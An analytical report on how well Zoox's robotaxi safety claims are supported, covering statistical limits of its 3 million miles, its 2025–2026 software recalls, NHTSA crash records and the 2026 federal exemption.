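Koopman defines an edge case as anything that the training data under-represents, including a new combination of ordinary things. For example, a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign is a pedestrian who may want to cross, so the car should stop and then go when the way is clear. If a road worker is holding a stop sign on a pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign. A system could recognise the person, the pole and the sign every time and still respond wrongly.

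Koopman doubts that developers will solve the problem by collecting more data, and argues that they have in effect conceded this by employing remote staff. That solution requires the robotaxi to detect that it needs help, but machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. Zoox's estimate allows for mistakes by remote staff, but in the framework that CleanTechnica reprinted, Zoox does not explain how it counts the times when a robotaxi should have called for help and didn't.

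The best answer to the problem of the long tail is that many odd scenes call for the same response. A robotaxi can brake for a fallen sofa, a person in a costume or a runaway bin without having trained on each one. Zoox's collision checker may help in this way if its geometric methods can detect an obstacle without identifying it. Zoox's hazard analyses can also find dangerous combinations before anyone encounters them on the road, and its simulator can then search through variations.

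Still, a search explores only the settings that engineers gave it. Varying the height of a van or the timing of a step will never produce heavy smoke, the subject of Zoox's July 2026 recall. It is unclear from the recall report whether Zoox had simulated smoke. Waymo's scenario database also had gaps, even though Waymo had far more driving to draw on. Koopman's argument does not establish how large the remaining risk is, but it shows that it is unsafe to assume the risk is small just because nobody has found it.

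### How much 3 million miles can confirm

Zoox's robotaxis drove the 3 million miles behind the company's confidence in its prediction, so those miles test the whole vehicle. Hommes did not specify to Axios which vehicles had driven them, but CleanTechnica's *Zoox Hits Big Milestone* (2026) quotes Zoox as reporting nearly two million autonomous miles "in our robotaxi" by March. Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026) reports that the robotaxi had passed 3 million miles on public roads in four cities by August.

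They are far too few to check the predicted death rate. If deaths happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is

e^(−rate × miles)

The chance of seeing no deaths falls to 5% when the death rate multiplied by the miles driven is about 3. So if a fleet drives 3 million miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is about one per million miles. The US average in 2024 was 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 83 million, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. A fleet with ten times that death rate would still have a 70% chance of driving 3 million miles without a death.

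A fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with the same confidence that it was no worse than the average. One death would raise that to about 395 million. Zoox's robotaxis added roughly a million miles between late March and early August 2026. At that pace they would need about 90 years to reach 250 million, though Zoox plans to expand. The exact requirement would differ for Zoox because it adjusts its human benchmark to the roads it uses.

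Predictions of collisions are much easier to check because there are more collisions. The table uses invented predictions for a fleet that drives 3 million miles, and an assumed outcome of 30 collisions, three injuries and no deaths.

| Outcome | Predicted rate | Expected number | True rates still plausible at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collisions | 1 per 100,000 miles | 30 | 1 per 70,000 to 1 per 150,000 miles |
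| Injuries | 1 per million miles | 3 | 1 per 340,000 to 1 per 4.8 million miles |
| Deaths | 1 per 100 million miles | 0.03 | Anything below about 1 per million miles |

Thirty collisions would be enough to rule out a true collision rate twice as high as predicted, but three injuries would be too few to rule out a true injury rate twice as high as predicted.

NHTSA had logged 123 collisions involving Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode by March 2026, according to The Next Web. That total may include Zoox's test cars, so an outsider can't simply divide it by the robotaxis' mileage to get their collision rate.

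Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, accept that evidence on milder crashes will arrive before evidence on deaths, but question how well it predicts deaths. One reason is that every vehicle in a fleet runs the same software, so a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it. The arithmetic above, however, depends on crashes being independent.

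Updates also weaken the evidence already collected. Koopman warns in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that any new software, equipment or operating area can make past results a worse guide to the future. Suppose Zoox drove its 3 million miles on six releases, 500,000 miles on each. At the collision rate in the table, Zoox would have about five collisions to check from the newest release. If that release had caused no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate would still be one per 167,000 miles.

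Treating each release as a new driver is too strict, because an update may leave most of the driving unchanged. Another good argument for simulation is that no company has a road record for software it has not yet released. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, accept that developers have to rely on predictions from testing when they first deploy a technology. If Zoox's predictions for six successive releases all matched what then happened, that would be evidence for its prediction method, even with few miles driven on each release.

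Hommes's confidence is therefore plausible for collisions, provided Zoox made its predictions before it saw the results, but less so for injuries. The 3 million miles provide almost no evidence about deaths, so that estimate depends on the calculation.

### What one total can hide

The total number of collisions can fall while one group of people becomes less safe. In the invented example from the previous section, two of the four collisions in 10 million miles involved pedestrians. Suppose an update prevents the other two collisions but causes one more with a pedestrian. The total falls from four to three, which improves the estimate from one collision per 2.5 million miles to one per 3.3 million, even though the risk to pedestrians rises by half.

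Koopman gives a deliberately extreme example in which self-driving cars replace all human drivers and cut US road deaths from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but everyone they kill is a child in a school crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Few people would call that safe. Koopman therefore treats being no worse than human drivers on average as only one of several conditions for safety. A robotaxi should also obey the rules of the road, avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups and have no specific defect of the kind that leads to a recall. It has to meet every condition, however well it does on the others.

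Some dangerous behaviour barely affects crash rates. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine may hit nobody but still harm people waiting for help elsewhere.

Koopman and Widen also question what the total is compared with. A new robotaxi with the latest safety equipment may look good beside the average car on the road, which is about 12 years old, even if its software drives worse than a person would in the same vehicle. Zoox says it adjusts its benchmark for road speed, but it does not mention adjusting for the age or equipment of the cars. This may not matter much to somebody crossing the road, because better brakes also prevent crashes, but it does matter if Zoox claims its software drives better than a person would.

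Zoox partly agrees with Koopman about the limits of totals. In the framework that CleanTechnica reprinted, it calls a measure based on severity and likelihood "not sufficient" for rare collision-avoidance scenarios. Its clearance process also covers near misses, traffic rules and a separate set of those scenarios, and it includes the ISO 26262 process for the vehicle's hardware. This is broadly similar to the set of conditions Koopman wants. But Zoox has not published the thresholds for these tests, so an outsider can't tell whether a robotaxi could pass despite a bad record in encounters with cyclists, for example.

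One argument against adding conditions comes from Kalra and Groves, who wrote in 2017 that self-driving cars should be deployed once they are slightly safer than human drivers, because waiting for safer cars would lead to more deaths. Koopman and Widen reply that a fleet cannot demonstrate a small reduction in deaths in its first years, as the arithmetic above shows. The other conditions are partly a way to judge safety until it can.

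Someone independent also has to check the tests. In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman defines an independent reviewer as one who is technically competent and has no substantial incentive to reach a particular answer. Even an honest employee would not qualify if their manager earns a bonus for launching on time. The reviewer's findings should also affect what the company does, and Koopman suggests asking whether its safety board can veto a release.

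In the framework, Zoox does not describe an outside assessor or anyone with such a veto. Hommes's department both builds the safety case and validates that the vehicles are safe, which is a weak arrangement by Koopman's standard. Publishing the method partly remedies this, because outside experts can now criticize its assumptions, but they cannot check the results without the figures.

### Crash records after deployment

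Waymo's researchers argue that the final test has to be what happens on the road. Scanlon and colleagues call the actual record the "gold standard", as distinct from projections made before deployment. Airbags show why both kinds of evidence are useful. Carmakers tested them for years before selling them, yet some early designs endangered passengers sitting out of position. One estimate attributes 320 deaths to airbag deployments up to the start of 2009. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives in the US by 2017.

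A study of this kind needs the miles driven as well as the crashes, and NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not require companies to report mileage. Scanlon and colleagues want developers to publish it, with enough detail to compare their fleets with human drivers in similar conditions. In San Francisco, one self-driving fleet did its early testing in areas where the crash rate for human drivers was below the county average. For its commercial service, it moved into busier areas, where the rate for comparable human driving was more than 30% above that average. A benchmark that ignored the move would have made the fleet look less safe than it was.

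Waymo has an interest in this standard. It had driven more than 220 million miles by August 2026, according to Axios, and Scanlon and colleagues knew of no other company that had shared both mileage and crash data for its deployed fleet. But they also ask for measures that would constrain Waymo, including access for independent researchers and benchmarks published in advance. Koopman, who is much more critical of the industry, agrees that confirming a lower death rate can take years of driving.

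Zoox could publish its predicted collision and injury rates for each city before a release goes into service, and the mileage and crashes for that release afterwards. This would be a useful first check well before Zoox has 250 million miles, because about 30 collisions would be enough for outside researchers to tell whether the prediction was wrong by a factor of two.

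## What the recalls, the road record and the federal exemption show

Zoox has to report safety defects and crashes to NHTSA, and those filings are outsiders' best evidence of what Zoox's testing missed. Most of them are Zoox's own accounts, but NHTSA can ask for the data behind them.

### Faults that testing missed

On June 20, 2026, an empty robotaxi came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. Quartz (2026) places the incident in Las Vegas. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), there were no cones around the scene. The robotaxi drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from remote staff, and first responders put cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox identified no injuries.

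Zoox's safety committee decided on July 7 to recall the software in all 105 robotaxis. The company carried out the recall by sending the vehicles a software update, which reached the fleet on July 15. Zoox reviewed its records for similar events and found none.

In the filing, Zoox says the update "enhances existing capability of detecting and responding to heavy smoke". Zoox also had operational measures for keeping robotaxis away from fires, but neither these nor the software kept this vehicle out. Zoox left the space for the cause blank. The smoke may have been thicker than the software could handle, or the software may have relied too much on cones. The recall covers only software installed since April 23, 2026, so an update that month may have introduced the fault or made it worse.

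Other companies' robotaxis have made similar mistakes. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers that the agency had documented several cases of robotaxis driving into active emergency scenes, according to The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

Zoox filed four other software recalls in 2025. The table's details of the March recall come from NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025) and a chronology NHTSA published. Details of the other three come from Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), *Report 25E037* (2025) and *Report 25E090* (2025). The vehicle counts include both robotaxis and Toyota test cars, and many vehicles appear in more than one row.

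| Filed | Trigger | Fault | Vehicles | Software fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Motorcycles ran into the back of two test cars in April 2024 | Unnecessarily hard braking | 258 | July 2024 (test cars), November 2024 (robotaxis) |
| May 1, 2025 | A robotaxi and a car collided in Las Vegas on April 8 | Above 40 mph, overconfident prediction that a car creeping out of a driveway would keep going | 270 | April 16–17, 2025 |
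| May 22, 2025 | An e-scooter rider hit a stopped robotaxi in San Francisco on May 8 and fell beside it; the robotaxi then began to move | At very low speed, the software could lose track of a person lying next to the vehicle | 270 | May 21, 2025 |
| December 2025 | A robotaxi made a wide right turn on August 26 and stopped in front of the oncoming lane | Unnecessary lane-line crossings at or near intersections | 332 | November 7 and December 19, 2025 |

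None of these four involved anything as unusual as a street full of smoke. Engineers can easily simulate a car creeping out of a driveway and vary the robotaxi's speed and the other car's stopping point. Two days after the Las Vegas collision, Zoox used simulation and analysis to establish that the fault occurred only above 40 mph. But the affected software had been on public roads since August 2024. Either Zoox's earlier tests had not tried this combination of speed and timing, or they had and Zoox had accepted the risk; the filing does not show which. The fault would have been harder to find before the crash than to diagnose afterwards, when engineers knew where to look.

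Zoox relied heavily on that diagnosis. On April 10 it resumed driverless operations wherever the maximum speed was below 40 mph, a day before it confirmed the root cause and about a week before the fleet had new software. If the simulator had been wrong about the speeds at which the fault occurs, Zoox would have put defective software back on streets where it could fail. Zoox reports no further collision of this kind, but a week of driving is only a weak test of the diagnosis.

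The e-scooter fault is harder to find in simulation. A simulator that gives the planner a ready-made list of nearby people would have missed it, because the vehicle's own list was wrong. Finding it would have taken realistic sensor data at very close range, or a mannequin on a test track. The robotaxi did not touch the fallen rider, who had minor injuries from the first impact. Zoox stopped all driverless operations for 13 days while it fixed the software and tested it in simulation, in robotaxis and in test cars.

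The event would barely affect a measure such as CIF, because the robotaxi's movement hurt nobody. But the robotaxi would still fail Koopman's separate condition about specific defects, even if its average were good, because it can drive off after losing track of a person beside its wheels.

The lane crossings show another way to miss a fault. Zoox identified 62 of them in its field data between late August and early December 2025, none of which led to a collision. Their causes included double-parked vehicles that the software mislabelled and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking an intersection. A search for collisions could easily miss this behaviour, because crossing a line is harmless in most runs and dangerous only if an oncoming driver fails to react. Zoox's first update, in November, addressed only some of the cases.

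The hard-braking recall is the clearest example of a dispute over how to judge risk. Zoox told NHTSA that, in its preliminary view, there was no defect because the situations were unlikely and the consequences mild. That is close to the reasoning behind CIF. However, NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concluded that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, such as a motorcyclist, and three caused injuries. Zoox then filed the recall, although it had finished updating the fleet four months earlier. NHTSA closed the investigation partly because Zoox's data showed that the update had resolved the problem.

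A good simulator or a test track could therefore have revealed most of the faults in these filings. This is stronger evidence that Zoox's tests were incomplete than that simulation is a poor method. However, the list probably under-represents unusual scenes, because the fleet has driven only about 3 million miles and common faults appear first.

Waymo's recalls show that such gaps also remain after far more driving. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). Waymo had had more than a dozen incidents in California and Arizona, according to Barmann's *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis* (2026), and had temporarily suspended its freeway service.

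The problem had come to light on the road, but the first fix did not end it. In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they could enter closed freeway lanes or fail to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, as Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). One of the two faults still had no fix at the end of the month. The filings came days after California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, as Sinkewicz reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (2026). Freeway closures are much more common than streets full of smoke, and Waymo had hundreds of millions of miles in which to learn about them.

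### Collision counts and crash rates

The recalls show particular faults but not how often Zoox's robotaxis crash. By March 2026, NHTSA had logged 123 collisions, according to The Next Web, and Zoox's robotaxis had driven nearly two million miles. Dividing the miles by the collisions gives one collision about every 16,000 miles, but this is not a valid crash rate.

One problem is that the collision count includes the Toyota test cars, but the mileage does not. The website Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports* lists the crashes that companies report under NHTSA's standing order, with the vehicle involved in each. Its 50 newest entries, which run to July 2026, include three from Zoox, of which two involve test cars and one involves a robotaxi.

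The total also includes both collisions that Zoox's software caused and collisions it could hardly have avoided. In March 2026, a test car in San Francisco stopped for a reversing pickup truck and honked as another car backed into it, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-14663*. The robotaxi in the July report, from Austin, was stationary when it and a passenger car collided, according to a separate Platform Aeronaut entry.

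Platform Aeronaut's records do not establish who was at fault in two crashes in February 2026. In one, a test car stopped abruptly in the rain and another car hit it from behind. The driver behind may have been too close, but Zoox had already recalled its software once for braking too hard. In the other, more serious crash, a test car changing lanes in Santa Monica and an SUV collided. Airbags inflated in both vehicles, and the report lists minor injuries.

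Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of the 123 collisions involved robotaxis and that the robotaxis' driving contributed to 10 of those. Over two million miles, robotaxis would then have one collision per 50,000 miles, and their driving would contribute to one per 200,000 miles. The second rate is less than a twelfth of the naive rate, which counts all 123 collisions, yet both are consistent with the same public total. A comparison with human drivers would also need to count the same kinds of crash for both, because people often do not report minor bumps.

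The best public mileage figures come from Zoox's filings with California's utilities regulator, which Platform Aeronaut has also compiled. They show about 333,000 miles of passenger service in the first half of 2026, including about 120,000 with passengers on board. The monthly totals combine driverless and supervised service, but the regulator's underlying files separate them. More than 98% of the trip records for April to June came from driverless vehicles. An outside researcher could therefore try to estimate a crash rate for driverless service in California, but the estimate would be very uncertain with only a few hundred thousand miles of data and would not cover Las Vegas. No independent crash-rate analysis for Zoox appears to be public as of early December 2026.

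Waymo has published much more than Zoox. It calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, according to a Carrier Management headline (2026).

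These results are good evidence that robotaxis can be safer than human drivers, but they concern different software in a different vehicle, so they don't show that Zoox's robotaxis are safer. Waymo's cars also drove into construction sites during the period when they achieved their good average. Zoox's fire-scene incident was not a collision either, so a collision count would leave it out.

### What the federal exemption covers

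The exemption that NHTSA granted Zoox in July 2026 mainly concerns the vehicle's equipment, so it does not settle whether Zoox's evidence is good enough.

US safety standards cover brakes, lamps, mirrors and other equipment, and carmakers certify that their own vehicles comply. Zoox had labelled its robotaxi as compliant. NHTSA inspected two of the vehicles and in December 2024 reported "multiple apparent noncompliances", according to its summary of the investigation. In August 2025 it gave Zoox an exemption for demonstration rides, on condition that Zoox cover or remove the statements of compliance. The exemption did not allow Zoox to charge fares, so the company needed a further exemption to run a commercial service.

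The commercial exemption runs from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028, according to NHTSA (2026), which published it in the Federal Register as 91 FR 48494. It allows up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years. NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* lists eight standards from which the robotaxi is partly exempt:

- windshield defrosting and defogging
- windshield wiping and washing
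- lamps and reflective devices
- rear visibility
- brake systems
- protection of occupants who strike the interior
- window glass
- occupant crash protection

Some of the exemptions are narrower than their names suggest. The crash protection exemption, for example, concerns where Zoox puts the airbag warning labels, according to Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas*. Many of the requirements exist to help a human driver see or operate the car.

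The legal basis for the exemption was that Zoox's vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets all the standards. According to Carrier Management, Morrison said that its systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle", but that NHTSA still wanted to make sure the driving system would "operate appropriately". An engineer can measure whether a robotaxi without a brake pedal stops in as short a distance as a car with one, but that test doesn't measure whether the software will notice a pedestrian behind a van in time to brake.

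NHTSA acknowledged this limit in the grant, which Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes. There are no federal performance requirements for software that replaces a human driver, and the agency "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when it decides on an exemption. The exemption is therefore not a federal finding that Zoox's simulations predict its crash rate or that its software drives better than a person. Rob Grant, a former executive at several self-driving companies, told Axios that NHTSA had put on record that driving performance is "not a central consideration" in meeting the standards. He expects this to help Tesla, which wants to certify its own Cybercab without seeking an exemption.

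NHTSA has more influence over the driving after the approval than before. Zoox must report crashes and other problems, such as inappropriate stops in the road. It must also publish maps of where its robotaxis operate and keep all its remote operators in the United States. NHTSA will also issue Operational Authorizations, which it can update and expand as the technology matures. Morrison said the agency could withdraw the exemption if it saw major safety issues.

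The wider reporting duty can reveal faults that cause no crash. Zoox told NHTSA about the fire-scene incident five days after it happened because the earlier demonstration exemption required it to. But this oversight relies mostly on observing vehicles already on public roads, and it does not give an outside expert the simulation results before a new version goes into service.

A larger fleet would produce road evidence faster. If Zoox ran all 5,000 vehicles for 100 miles a day each, they would cover 250 million miles in 500 days. At Zoox's 2026 pace, that distance would take roughly 90 years. A larger fleet would also expose many more people to a faulty update.

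Opinion is divided on whether to accept that exchange. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, "strongly supports" the exemption, arguing that it would speed up the deployment of safe automated vehicles and help maintain US leadership (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*). Cathy Chase, who heads a road-safety campaign group, told Axios that there was a "finger on the scale" for mass deployment and "no evidence yet" that autonomous vehicles are safe. Her claim about the evidence is too strong for the industry as a whole, given Waymo's record, but it is much closer to the truth about the *public* evidence on Zoox.

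Commenters also lacked some details because the application that NHTSA (2025) opened to the public had redactions where Zoox had asked for confidential treatment. The public file later included an owner's manual, first-responder training material, Zoox's answers to NHTSA's questions and a public version of its confidential appendices. A company can have good commercial reasons to keep its test methods secret, but the redactions made it harder to challenge or defend Zoox's safety evidence.

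Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, also called for regulation in an August 2026 interview about the fire-scene incident (Moriarty, 2026, *Zoox CEO says autonomous vehicles need regulation*). Zoox has meanwhile expanded its service, and in September it began serving its first airport, in Las Vegas (Fox Business, 2026, *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport*).

NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium called A2SCEND to gather data for the first performance standards for automated vehicles, according to the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The law requires such standards to be objective, which is difficult because good driving depends so much on the situation. A brake test measures stopping distance, but to test how a robotaxi behaves near a fire, somebody has to specify the smoke, the cones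 and the correct response.

The agency is also updating its technical guidance for the first time since 2017. The new guidance will cover encounters with emergency responders and behaviour after a crash, both of which have come up in Zoox recalls.

NHTSA aims to finish the standards before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*. Zoox's exemption expires six months earlier, so NHTSA may have to decide on renewal before any federal standard for the driving itself exists.
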